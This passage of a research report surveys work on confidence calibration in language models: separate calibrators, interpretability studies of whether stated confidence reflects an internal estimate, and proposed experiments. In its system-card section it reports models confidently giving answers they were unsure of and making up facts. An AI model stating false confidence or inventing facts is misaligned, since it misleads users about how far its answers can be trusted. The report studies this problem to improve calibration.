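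*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained one calibrator for agents on seven question sets and applied it to GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. The calibrator gave the best calibration of the methods compared on GAIA, though transfer generally worked best between similar tasks. Because the calibrator is separate from the model, its success doesn't show that an agent has learned to state its own confidence.

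A separate calibrator can also stop fitting the model as the model changes. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a calibrator trained at one stage of a model's training kept an ECE between 0.092 and 0.119 at other stages. It also improved calibration for models trained with DCPO, but became less reliable for RLCR models later in their training.

Nobody has shown publicly whether confidence rewards work as well, or as badly, in the much larger language models that most people use. Bereket and Leskovec, Ma and colleagues, and Lee and Lee trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the other results on confidence rewards in this report come from models of similar size. Yang and colleagues tested a model with 20 billion parameters but didn't train it to state its confidence.

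Leading laboratories describe some related behaviour in their system cards, the safety and capability reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model also made up facts slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. The card has a separate test for overconfidence, but its summary gives no calibration error and doesn't mention a reward for stated confidence.

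Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it couldn't look anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Greater capability doesn't remove the problem, but these reports can't show whether a proper reward would.

### An inner estimate or a learned style

Anthropic needs some sign of doubt other than an answer's wording to say that Opus 5 was unsure of an answer it gave confidently. Researchers disagree about how closely a model's stated confidence follows any internal estimate of whether its answer is right. If it does follow one, a reward can improve how the model reports that estimate, but if stated confidence is mostly a style of speaking, training may only teach the model to sound more modest.

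Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues provide the best evidence for an inner estimate in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, each followed by a request for a confidence level. The model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break right after the answer can't depend on the request. Changing the activations at that point still raised or lowered the confidence it stated.

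They then copied these activations from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. The main results also held for a smaller Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

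So the stated number reflects something the model computes about its answer before anyone asks for its confidence, but it isn't necessarily a good estimate of correctness. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, below the 0.75 that Kumaran and colleagues got from the average token probability.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence for the other side. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's estimates correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got each question right. The direction in the activations that predicted accuracy was almost at right angles to the one that predicted stated confidence. Measured a different way, the two directions opposed each other when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response (cosine similarity −0.63), but not when it only gave a rating (+0.26).

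Researchers could also raise or lower stated confidence directly. A direction found on maths problems moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on trivia questions from 24% to as low as 6% or as high as 77%. One would expect a general control like this if confidence were largely a style. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) similarly traces much of the overconfidence to a few components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

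The right angle is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model has thousands of activations, many of them correlated, so two probes can weight them very differently and still make similar predictions. The two sides are also partly compatible, since a model could form a rough estimate as it answers and then inflate it when putting it into words. Miao and Ungar themselves believe the information is present and the model fails to use it. When they adjusted stated confidence to match the probe's estimate, calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven.

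*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) both examined ordinary released models, so neither settles what a calibration reward does. The first notes that most benchmarks use only one prompt, and the second warns that a change of tone can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. Varying the wording of the request would therefore be an easy first test for models trained with such a reward. If training had improved a model's access to an internal estimate of its confidence, the model should rank its answers in much the same order whether it gives percentages, uses words or chooses which questions to decline.

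A more direct test would repeat Kumaran and colleagues' interventions before and after RLCR training, applying them to the activations that predict accuracy. If the reward connects stated confidence to those activations, changing them should shift stated confidence more after training than before, including on subjects the training didn't cover.

The most telling experiment would change what the model knows after confidence training ends. Researchers could teach it half of a set of invented facts through ordinary text that doesn't mention confidence, then ask it about all of them. If the model's stated confidence reflects an inner estimate, it should rise for the facts it has learned and stay low for the rest. If the model has only learned to sound unsure about obscure questions, its confidence should be about the same for both halves.
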